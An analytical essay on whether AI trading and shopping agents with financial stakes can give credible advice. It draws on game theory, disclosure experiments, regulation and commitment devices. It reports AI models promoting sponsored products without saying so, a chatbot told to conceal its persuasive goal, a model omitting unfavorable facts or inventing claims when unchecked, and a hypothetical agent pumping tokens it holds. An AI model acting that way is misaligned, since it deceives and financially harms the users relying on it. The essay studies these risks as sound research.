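Counting right and wrong tips can also hide how much the lies cost followers. If one tip in ten is a lie, and each lie attracts ten times as much money as an honest tip, more than half of the followers' money follows the lies.

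A short record is even less reliable when there are many advisers to choose from. Among 1,000 agents that guess, about one will get ten yes-or-no calls right in a row. A skilled agent that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of the same run. In a group of ten such skilled agents and 1,000 guessers, a perfect run of ten is about equally likely to come from a skilled agent or a guesser. A perfect run of 20 in the same group is about 120 times as likely to come from a skilled agent, but only about one skilled agent in 87 would achieve it.

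An operator can deliberately produce an agent whose good track record is due to luck. It could launch 1,000 agents that guess, shut down those that are wrong after each prediction, and after ten predictions advertise the one left to people who don't see the other 999.

### How wanting a good record changes the advice

An adviser with no stake in the asset may still want to look competent. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert whose only goal is a reputation for having accurate information. Such an expert usually doesn't report honestly, even though an evaluator compares the report with what happens.

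Suppose everyone thinks a token has a 90% chance of rising, but an adviser's 80% reliable signal says it will fall. Combining the two still gives a 69% chance of a rise, so an adviser that wants to be right will predict a rise and hide its signal. In the paper's simplest case, with two possible signals and two outcomes, an expert with this average reliability reports truthfully only if the initial chance of a rise is between 20% and 80%. An adviser that always agreed with a 90% consensus would be right 90% of the time and tell its followers nothing new.

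With a continuous range of signals, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that full honesty is impossible except in special cases. Experts lean toward what people already expect, because an extreme prediction looks like the product of a bad signal. Their earlier *Professional Advice* (1999) finds that experts can credibly say which way the evidence points but not how strongly, and that evaluators learn slowly who is able. Competition doesn't help if the experts' signals are independent given the outcome and each expert maximizes an expected payoff that depends on relative reputation, because each then behaves as it would alone.

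In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested the theory on 94 people. A reporter saw the color of a ball's shell and reported it to an evaluator, who then saw the color of the ball's hidden core. In half of the urns the shell always matched the core, and in the other half it revealed nothing about the core. Reporters earned more when the evaluator thought their ball came from an informative urn. They could misreport an orange shell as blue, but had to report a blue shell truthfully.

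When 60% of cores were blue, a core with an orange shell was probably orange, so honesty could be an equilibrium. When 80% were blue, a core with an orange shell was still more likely to be blue, so honesty could not be an equilibrium. Reporters planned to tell the truth 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Truth-telling fell, as predicted, but just over half of the plans were dishonest even in the first case. About 30% of participants reported truthfully most of the time in both cases.

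Evaluators gave too much credit for accuracy when 80% of the cores were blue. In that case, they put the chance of an informative urn at 56% on average after a correct report of blue and 30% after a wrong one. With 60% blue cores, the figures were 54% and 35%. The gap should have been smaller with 80% blue cores, because reporters were saying "blue" more often whatever they saw. When computerized evaluators took every report at face value, reporters learned to be honest in the 60% case.

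#### Early predictions

The timing of a prediction can help followers judge it. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) model an adviser that is either an expert, who may learn the outcome of an event in advance, or a quack, who never does. The adviser knows which it is, and can make one prediction at any time before the event or stay silent.

The table covers their two-period version. Followers start with a 50% belief that the adviser is an expert. An expert has a 50% chance of learning the outcome in the first period and, if it doesn't, the same chance in the second. The adviser's payoff is the square of the odds that it is an expert, so a top reputation is worth disproportionately more than a good one.

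| | Belief that it is an expert, just after the prediction | Belief if the prediction proves right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts in period 1 | 49% | 66% |
| Predicts in period 2 | 47% | 64% |

A silent adviser's reputation rises to 51% after the first period and 56% after the second. A wrong prediction reduces an adviser's reputation to zero, because experts in this equilibrium speak only when they know the answer.

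Early predictions have to earn a larger reward, or experts would wait. The larger reward attracts experts more than quacks, because an expert is certain to collect it and a quack collects it only half the time. Silence also has to improve the adviser's reputation enough that quacks don't all rush to predict early. The differences in this example are small, but Smirnov and Starkov cite several studies of earnings forecasts in which earlier predictions were more informative. Researchers have usually explained this by saying that later analysts copy earlier ones, but the model predicts it even without copying.

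Quacks make predictions only because the reward for looking like a top expert is large. An operator that can launch many agents has a similar reason to gamble, since one celebrated success can earn enough to cover the losses from all the failures.

#### Honest advisers who avoid looking biased

A concern for reputation can also silence an honest adviser. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a good adviser, who shares the follower's interests, and a bad one, who wants the follower to buy as much as possible. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and each gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, but the good adviser reports its signal while the bad one always says "buy".

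If the adviser says "buy" and the asset does well, the chance that the adviser is good still falls, from 50% to 44%. If the asset does badly, that chance falls to 17%. Saying "don't buy" proves that the adviser is good, even if the asset then does very well. A good adviser that wants people to listen next time may therefore avoid recommending a good investment.

Morris shows that if a good adviser cares enough about its reputation, its messages convey nothing in equilibrium. Followers still benefit from judging advisers by their past messages, because bad advisers slant their advice less and followers learn which advisers are good. These benefits can outweigh the loss of honest advice or fall short of it, depending on the model's parameters.

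### What happened after influencers' tips

Merkley, Pacelli, Piorkowski and Williams measured what followers of well-known human advisers would have earned. They collected about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent crypto influencers, covering more than 1,600 crypto assets over two years ending in December 2022. The Kelley School of Business reports these average returns:

| Period after the tweet | Average return |
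|---|---|
| First day | +1.83% |
| First two days | +1.57% |
| Day 2 to day 5 | −1.02% |
| Cumulative return ending on day 10 | −2.24% |
| Cumulative return ending on day 30 | −6.53% |

More than half of the initial gain disappeared within five days. The researchers roughly estimate that someone who bought small, lesser-known tokens on the day of the tweet and held them for 30 days would have lost 7.9%. Later returns were worse when the influencer claimed to be an expert, and worse still when a self-described expert had a large following. In ProMarket's *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023), a co-author draws the same conclusion about average losses.

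The pattern fits a pump and dump, but it doesn't prove one. Williams suggests that some influencers may just be following trends or promoting whatever gets them attention. In either case, the same tips make a good record if the scorer checks prices after one day, but a bad one if the scorer checks after 30 days. Piorkowski notes that a follower could profit only by selling soon after the tweet, which often isn't possible.

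### What an AI agent's record covers

An AI agent can build the same kind of flattering record without any foresight. The agent that bought tokens at $1.00 and promoted them until they reached $1.20 could list the rise as a correct prediction and a 20% gain. The record would attract more followers, whose purchases would make the next prediction come true.

An operator can also replace the model, rewrite the prompt or sign a new commission deal without changing the agent's name. If it does so every six months, an agent that gives one tip a day will give about 180 before its record effectively starts over, well short of the 300 in the earlier calculation. It helps somewhat if followers know that an agent may have changed. If they keep looking for signs of change, a good operator has to keep proving itself. According to Mathevet and colleagues, Mailath and Samuelson found that reputation can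 regain its role when advisers' types change over time.

Rapid replacement also makes lying more tempting. Suppose an agent earns $2 a month from each follower by giving honest advice, and a lie would earn $50 from each but end the business. If there is a 2% chance each month that a competitor will take over the business anyway, honest advice will earn about $100 per follower on average, so lying would lose money. If the chance is 10%, honest advice will earn only about $20, and lying becomes more profitable. An operator that expects a better model to replace its agent may decide to profit from a lie before that happens.

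An agent can also easily take a new name, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues, so followers have reason to distrust every new agent, including the honest ones.

Finally, many agents may be copies of one model. A hundred of them may have good records because they all made the same lucky call. A copy may also have a different prompt or operator from the one that earned the record. In the flight-booking study by Wu and colleagues, the system prompt changed how often models recommended the sponsored ticket, so a model's record on one company's website is weak evidence of its honesty on another's.

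### A record that would be informative

The record should contain time-stamped predictions that the operator can't edit or delete. Each prediction needs a deadline and a clear test of success, because a prediction like "this token will rise" eventually comes true for almost any token that survives. Predictions made well before the event deserve more weight than those made when the answer is nearly obvious.

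A track record should include every call by every agent the operator has run, including the ones it shut down. An independent service could keep track of these agents by registering each one before its first call, although an operator might still register some under other people's names.

Whoever scores an agent's track record should use outcomes that the agent and its followers can't influence, such as a company's audited revenue. For price predictions, the scorer could measure from the price a follower could get after reading the tip, and wait long enough for any temporary rise to fade. The scorer should also compare the agent's predictions with the market or consensus forecast at the time, so that the agent gets no credit for agreeing with everyone.

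A follower could detect lies much more easily by separating tips according to whether the operator has a stake in them. Suppose the adviser that lies in a tenth of its tips lies exactly when its operator has a position. It is right on only 20% of those tips, while an honest adviser is right on 80%. A follower who knew which tips these were could tell the two advisers apart at odds of 20 to 1 after seeing about five of them on average. That would take about 50 tips in all, instead of the 300 needed without separating them.

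The record should also identify the version of the model and prompt behind each tip, and how much money was at stake. A follower might start with small amounts and increase them as the record grows. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) study a repeated game and find that stakes grow over time when the possible conflict of interest is large, though in their model the receiver's interests are unknown, not the adviser's. Starting small limits the damage from an adviser that lies early, but it doesn't show whether an adviser with 300 accurate tips, each with $100 at stake, would lie when a lie could earn it $10,000.

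## Does telling people about the stake protect them?

Lawmakers often deal with conflicts of interest by making advisers disclose them, but in several experiments disclosure left followers worse off. Knowing about an adviser's stake should make followers harder to mislead, because they can allow for it from the first tip, without waiting for a track record.

An adviser can disclose its evidence about a token, or it can disclose that it has a stake in the token. The economic case for disclosing the evidence is stronger.

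### What silence reveals

Suppose a token is equally likely to be worth $20, $40 or $90. An adviser that wants a high price has a report proving the token's actual value. It can publish the report or stay silent, but it can't fake one. If followers inferred nothing from its silence, they would pay the average, $50.

An adviser with a $90 token will publish the report. Followers who understand this infer that a silent adviser's token is worth $20 or $40, so they pay $30. That gives an adviser with a $40 token a reason to publish too. Only an adviser with a $20 token then stays silent, so followers who see no report know the token is worth $20.

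In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman earns a commission that rises with the amount sold. He can conceal facts about the product but can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Economists call this *unraveling*, and the other classic treatment is Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. The buyer doesn't need to know the size of the commission, only that the salesman always wants to sell more.

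The argument fails if followers can't tell whether the adviser has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, the manager may have no information to reveal and, if so, can't prove it.

Suppose the adviser in the example has a report only half the time. It still publishes the report when the token is worth $90. A silent adviser may have no report, in which case its token is worth $50 on average, or it may be hiding a value of $20 or $40. Averaged over these cases, a silent adviser's token is worth $42, so an adviser that can prove its token is worth only $20 or $40 does better by staying silent. If advisers had reports 80% of the time, a silent adviser's token would be worth only about $33 on average,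 and advisers would hide only the $20 value.

The manager in Dye's model gains only when the share price rises. In Gao and Lu's model, the investor with the coffee-chain receipts can also profit from a fall by selling short. It therefore always publishes its first piece of evidence, because silence would leave the price unchanged and earn it nothing.

### Language models that choose what to reveal

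Most advice mixes claims that the recipient can check with claims they can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle this mixture. One model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another estimates the truth. Each case has 12 or 24 attributes. Half of them can be checked, but the receiving model doesn't have enough checks to cover that half. The sending model pays a fee for each claim it makes and a penalty if a check exposes a lie.

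The researchers varied the rules with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every attribute Grok mentioned, the inventions mostly stopped, but Grok left out unfavorable attributes. GPT-5 mini's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking and least accurate with no checking, so checking helped despite the omissions.

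Unraveling requires the receiver to assume the worst about whatever is missing. But in the main tournament's 24-attribute version, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on average treated missing attributes as about normal. Extreme suspicion would also have been a mistake, because the fees gave senders an innocent reason to omit attributes. As a sender, GPT-4.1 mini never lied, but it omitted more than half of the attributes, weighted by importance.

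### What a notice about the stake leaves out

Followers learn about the token from evidence an adviser publishes, but a disclosed stake gives them information about the adviser, and they have to work out for themselves how the stake affected the advice.

A notice such as "I may hold this asset" doesn't tell followers enough to correct for the adviser's bias. Suppose an adviser raises its estimate of a token's value by 20 cents when it is long and lowers it by 20 cents when it is short. A follower who reads this notice and an estimate of $1.00 can't tell whether the honest estimate is $0.80, $1.00 or $1.20. The notice also omits the size of the position and when the adviser plans to close it.

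If a company attaches the same notice to everything, the notice contains no information about any particular tip. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, quotes one in which the broker Charles Schwab discloses that the firm, its employees, directors and consultants, and their clients "may have" positions in the companies mentioned.

More specific warnings don't necessarily help. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate numbers such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. One group read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted a high answer, a second that it came from someone who wanted a low one, and a third that it was random. A fourth read a vague warning like Schwab's. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. With about 28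 students per warning, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Disclosing the stake can also lead an adviser to publish less evidence. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, models a seller who earns more on some products than on others. If buyers don't know which, the seller has a reason to publish information that steers them toward the more profitable ones. Revealing the profits removes this reason, so the seller may publish less, and buyers can end up worse off.

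### Coin jars

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or followers and had them estimate the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Followers read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate.

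Advisers in one group also earned more when the follower was accurate, while advisers in the other two groups earned more when the follower guessed too high. In one of those two groups, followers read in bold type under the suggestion that the adviser's pay depended on how high the follower guessed. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The table shows averages from Cain's dissertation.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
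|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Follower's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of follower's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Follower's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers suggested values $4.00 higher when their conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was hidden. The people they advised moved further from the suggestions when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, their average error was 30% larger and they earned 21% less.

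The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, but the fall in followers' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People also tended to underestimate how much was in the jars. Even advisers with no conflict of interest suggested too little on average, so exaggerated advice could happen to be closer to the truth, and followers who discounted it could end up further away.

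Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect followers to discount what they say, and because they feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned.

A company that keeps whichever prompt sells the most could produce the first effect without planning to. If a disclosure makes customers trust recommendations less, the prompt the company keeps will probably praise the product more strongly.

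### Houses and dice

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments. In one, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which they could judge better than jars of coins. Each follower kept the same adviser for four rounds and learned some of the true prices during them.

The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that followers discounted the conflicted advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, but still earned less than followers who didn't know.

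Disclosure can also pressure followers to accept bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which followers chose between two dice games. One game was worth more than twice as much on average, and about 92% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers could win a prize only if the follower chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended the worse game, 52% of followers chose it if the adviser kept the conflict secret, and 81% chose it if the adviser disclosed the conflict.

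These followers trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing, since refusing could look like an accusation of dishonesty. They were less likely to give in if someone else secretly told them about the conflict, if they chose in private, or if they had time to think. Someone reading an AI agent's recommendation usually decides in private and may not care about offending a program, so this pressure could be weaker with AI advisers.

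### When disclosure has helped

In Chung and Harbaugh's experiment with two products, advisers with unequal commissions lied less often when followers knew about the commissions. Loewenstein and colleagues cite studies suggesting that disclosure works better when followers can punish biased advisers or get many rounds of feedback.

Comparison with an unbiased source can help too. In one of the 2011 experiments, people took a single piece of advice from an adviser with a conflict of interest almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. But the comparison seemed to help only when they received both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that this adviser's advice was clearly biased.

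Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection is reasonable for doctors, who may not realize that a payment has influenced them, but weaker for an AI agent whose operator told it to promote a product, provided the disclosure includes that instruction.

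Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition can replace disclosure only if clients eventually find out who misled them, and that is harder when the advice is about a retirement plan than when it is about a jar of coins.

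### Labels on AI advice

Advertising has made disclosure a practical question for chatbots. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Qiu and Mei (2026) observe in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that the major systems keep ads visibly separate from the chatbot's answers. But users often miss ads that are part of the answer, like the sponsored flights that models promoted without mentioning the sponsorship.

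In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a label in this harder case. They randomly designated a fifth of the books in a real catalog as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from the catalog. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B or Gemini 3 Pro. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

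| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuading people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

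The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published margins of error, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase.

Participants also had little reason to avoid the sponsored books, because they were no worse than the others on average. A label might matter more if the sponsored product cost twice as much. But people don't seem to have fully taken in the warning. After the experiment, the researchers explained the persuasion and let participants exchange their book for $1. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, and it fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and labels.

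A more detailed disclosure had a larger effect in a study of political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content came from AI. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little.

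A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for, described its method and told it to conceal its goal. Support rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others.

It isn't clear why this disclosure worked better than the one in the book experiment. Participants in both studies could see what the chatbot was promoting, but only the political study's disclosure revealed an order to hide the goal, which may have made people feel tricked. Choosing a book is also very different from judging a policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all the disclosed information together, so they can't say which part mattered.

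People can become harder to persuade without becoming better informed. The political chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and people who discounted everything it wrote may have ignored some good arguments. Publishing an AI's instructions also reveals only the stakes written in them. If an operator chose a prompt for the trading revenue it brings in, the prompt itself may never mention money.

Labels on financial advice have the same limits if they name the source but not the stake. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults advice with the same facts and recommendations in three styles. Participants rated the expert style above the AI style on 8 of 10 measures even without labels. Correct labels changed little, but wrong labels had more effect. Participants rated AI-style advice higher for overall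 quality and fit with the person's situation when its label named a human source. None of the labels told participants who would profit from the advice.

### What the law requires

In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a newsletter publisher that behaved much like the agent with 10,000 tokens. The publisher repeatedly bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as long-term investments, and sold them at a profit after the price rose. The court ruled that an investment adviser defrauds its clients if it does this without telling them, even if nobody proves that it intended to harm them or that they lost money. Under this rule, an adviser can continue the practice if it discloses it.

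The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires people who produce investment recommendations to disclose their interests. Its detailed rules require professional analysts to state whether they are long or short if their net position exceeds 0.5% of a company's share capital. Readers then learn whether the analyst is betting on a rise or a fall, which "I may hold this asset" doesn't tell them, but not when the analyst plans to close the position. The EU's law on crypto-assets also prohibits people from taking a position in an asset, commenting on it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price, unless they disclose the conflict of interest when they comment.

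Rules written specifically for AI focus on information other than the stake. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This kind of label made no difference in the UK experiment.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), warns that companies that develop or deploy AI agents have no requirement or standard method for disclosing their conflicts of interest. The warning covers agents in general, but a registered investment adviser such as Coinbase Advisors has to disclose its conflicts whether or not it uses AI. The gap matters most for agents outside these regulated businesses, such as Amazon's shopping agent, which doesn't tell users how it weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

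The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has guidelines that call for disclosing connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these should in theory cover AI agents, but nobody knows whether or how regulators will enforce them. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the commission and forbid agents from benefiting the provider in ways that harm the user. Its prospects were uncertain when the brief appeared.

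The brief argues for a duty of loyalty because disclosure helps people only if they have the time and skill to evaluate it and can take their business elsewhere. Users of an agent may never see the options it rejected. And if they have let it trade without asking them, it may buy the token before they read any notice about who profits.

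## Can rules that bind the agent in advance make its advice credible?

Disclosure reveals the adviser's stake to followers but leaves the adviser free to act on it. A *commitment* limits that freedom through a restriction that the adviser accepts before it learns its information and can't escape afterward, such as a fixed rule for its recommendations or a ban on trading what it recommends. A promise to follow such a restriction doesn't bind the adviser unless something enforces it.

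### Rules about what to report

A binding rule can make a biased adviser believable, but the adviser may choose a rule that mostly benefits itself. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates both points with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without a binding rule, the prosecutor could say anything, so "guilty" would carry no information and the judge would acquit everyone.

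Suppose instead that the prosecutor has to design an investigation in advance, by deciding which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and that the law requires a full and honest report of the result. The prosecutor's best design always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
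|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Half of the people whose results point to guilt really are guilty, which is just enough to convince her.

But the judge gains nothing from this investigation. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone. A fully revealing investigation would make her right every time, but it would produce only 30 convictions, so the prosecutor doesn't choose it.

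The same thing can happen in the earlier token example. Half of the tokens were sound, a follower gained $10 from a sound token and lost $20 on a worthless one, and the adviser earned $1 per sale. Without a rule, nobody bought. If the adviser could bind itself to a rule of its choice, it would recommend every sound token and half of the worthless ones. Two-thirds of the recommended tokens would then be sound, which is just enough for the follower to buy. On average, the adviser would earn 75 cents per token and the follower would still gain nothing.

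If the follower could write the rule, the adviser would recommend only sound tokens. The follower would gain $5 per token on average and the adviser would earn 50 cents, so both would do better than with no rule.

A follower who can't write the rule could still insist on a higher standard. If the adviser knew that the follower would ignore any recommendation with less than a 90% chance of being right, its best rule would recommend only one in nine of the worthless tokens. The follower would then gain about $3.89 per token. But the follower would have to turn down recommendations that are 70% reliable, even though buying on them would be profitable on average. A trading platform or regulator may find it easier to keep to this standard than an individual follower would.

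#### Rules that sometimes fail

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the result. Real rules are less secure, because an operator may be able to change a prompt or edit a report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin studies this problem through the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever a political leader wants.

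In the token example, suppose the operator secretly overrides the rule a quarter of the time and recommends the token whatever its quality. The adviser can make up for this with a stricter rule that recommends only a third of the worthless tokens. Followers will still buy, because two-thirds of the recommended tokens are sound. If the operator overrides the rule half the time, the rule has to exclude every worthless token. If the overrides are more frequent than that, followers stop buying altogether. A rule that is occasionally overridden can therefore work as well as one that never is, but its credibility can also collapse suddenly.

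### Restrictions that remove the motive

It is hard to write a rule that defines honest advice about every token. It may be easier to restrict what the adviser can own or trade, so that it has less to gain from a lie. Four such restrictions work in different ways:

| Restriction | Stake it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No holdings in what the adviser recommends | Selling to followers, trading before a tip, betting on an outcome the forecast can change | No trading profit to pay for research |
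| A waiting period between advice and trade | Trading around a tip | The adviser can't react to news |
| Trades announced beforehand | Secretly selling to followers or trading around a tip | Other traders can act first |
| Separate agents for advice and trading | Any position the advising agent doesn't know about | Followers lose what the trading agent knows |

None of these restrictions removes a commission. The operator would have to charge a flat fee instead, since even equal commissions reward making a sale.

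A *ban on holdings* has to continue after the agent gives its advice. In Klumpp's model, an agent that owns nothing when it speaks can still announce false bad news and then buy at the lower price. The ban also has to cover the operator's accounts and any contract whose value depends on the forecast, like the bet that a bank would lose its deposits.

A *waiting period* works only if it lasts longer than the effect of a false tip. After the crypto influencers' tweets, for example, the average gain had turned into a loss by the tenth day, so an influencer who bought just before an average tweet could have profited by selling after one day but not after ten. Waiting doesn't help with the bet on the bank, because the forecast causes lasting damage and the adviser can collect when the contract pays.

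A fixed waiting period can also give the adviser a reason to hide bad news. Suppose an agent recommends a token that it owns and can't sell for ten days. On the second day, it finds a serious flaw in the token's code. If it warns its followers, they will sell before it can, so it gains by saying nothing until the tenth day and selling first at the higher price. A wait that lasts until the token's value is known avoids this problem, but for some investments that could take years.

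*Announcing trades beforehand* makes a pump and dump harder. If the agent with 10,000 tokens had to announce its sale a day in advance, its followers would see "buy this token" next to "I am about to sell mine". The rule would also hurt an honest agent that sells because it needs cash, since buyers would suspect that it had bad news and offer less.

With *separate agents*, the advising agent can't see what the trading agent holds, so it can't tailor individual tips to those holdings. This protects followers only if the trading agent also can't see recommendations before the public does. Otherwise it could buy first. Even if the agents never exchange a message, the operator can undo the separation by keeping whichever advice prompt makes the trading agent the most money.

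### Why trading in public is expensive

Announcing trades can be costly for followers as well as the adviser, especially if the agent invests on their behalf. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *collective investment algorithms* for trading strategies that many investors share. Its proofs explain the tradeoff mentioned earlier between secrecy, which favors insiders, and openness, which favors outsiders.

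If an algorithm's trading strategy is fully public, insiders can't make more money from its trades than people who have only public information. To do so, they would have to predict something about the trades that the public can't, which would mean the strategy was at least partly private.

But if the strategy is public, anyone can predict its trades. Suppose the algorithm predicts that a token will rise from $10 to $15 and is about to buy 500 units. An outsider can copy it by buying first, which raises the price the algorithm pays. The outsider can also sandwich the order by buying 5 units just before it and selling them just after, which makes money even if the algorithm's prediction is wrong.

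The algorithm could protect a single trade by canceling it if the price has moved at all. This defense fails when the algorithm faces the same outsider repeatedly. The outsider can push the price up far enough to cancel the trade, and threaten to do so every time unless the algorithm accepts a slightly worse price. Carrying out the threat costs the outsider money, so the threat might not be credible. But the outsider can bind itself to the threat with an automatic program on the blockchain, and this commitment helps it exploit investors. Fábrega and colleagues prove that the algorithm then does better by giving up part of its profit in every round.

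One simulation gave an algorithm perfect knowledge of future prices, using data from a crypto exchange between June 2024 and July 2025. The algorithm lost profit to an outsider under all 3,072 combinations of settings. In the examples reported in detail, an outsider that copied the trades took nearly all of the profit, while one that traded just before and after each of them reduced it by 27.6%. A private algorithm lost 17.8% when it leaked only whether it was about to buy or sell.

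An ordinary agent would have less to lose, because it can't predict prices perfectly and copying it would be riskier. Small trades are also fairly safe. In one simulated market, a sandwich attack cost the outsider at least 0.1% of the money they put into it, so attacking a trade that barely moved the price wasn't worthwhile. An agent with a few thousand dollars could probably announce its trades in a large market without much harm, but one that trades for a million followers could not.

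An agent could commit to its trades in advance, without letting others trade ahead of it, by publishing a sealed record of its plans. Before giving a tip, it would post a cryptographic fingerprint of its intended trades. After trading, it would reveal the plan that matches the fingerprint, so followers could check that it had stuck to the plan. The agent would have to reveal every plan it had posted. Otherwise, it could post several and reveal only the most flattering one. Followers would also learn about a suspicious sale too late to avoid buying.

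### Paying for the research

A ban on trading may leave followers with an adviser that is honest but uninformed. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that nobody would pay for information without earning a return on it, and the ban removes one such return, trading profits.

Suppose an asset trades at $0.50, and $2,000 of research gives an agent the 80% reliable signal from the earlier examples. If the signal is good, the agent can buy 10,000 units worth $0.80 each on average, for an expected gain of $3,000. If the signal is bad, it can expect to make the same amount by selling short. Either way, it expects to keep $1,000 after paying for the research. If the agent were banned from trading, it would have to recover the $2,000 from fees, perhaps by charging 200 subscribers $10 each. They would pay only if they already trusted the agent and expected to trade before the price reflected the news.

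The objection is strong when an adviser has few followers or its research is expensive, but weaker when an agent can analyze public documents cheaply or has so many subscribers that a small fee from each covers the cost.

Under a lock-up like the one in the earlier example, an agent buys before giving its advice and can't trade again through any account until the asset's value is known. It keeps its expected profit and gains nothing by lying, so long as its advice can't affect that value. But it also has no financial reason to tell the truth or to publish anything. Followers could pay it a flat fee for publishing, plus a small amount for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The accuracy payment could be small because it wouldn't have to outweigh any profit from lying.

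### What software and hardware can prove

Some agents can prove that they follow a rule, so followers don't have to take the operator's word for it. But each available method proves something narrower than "this advice is honest".

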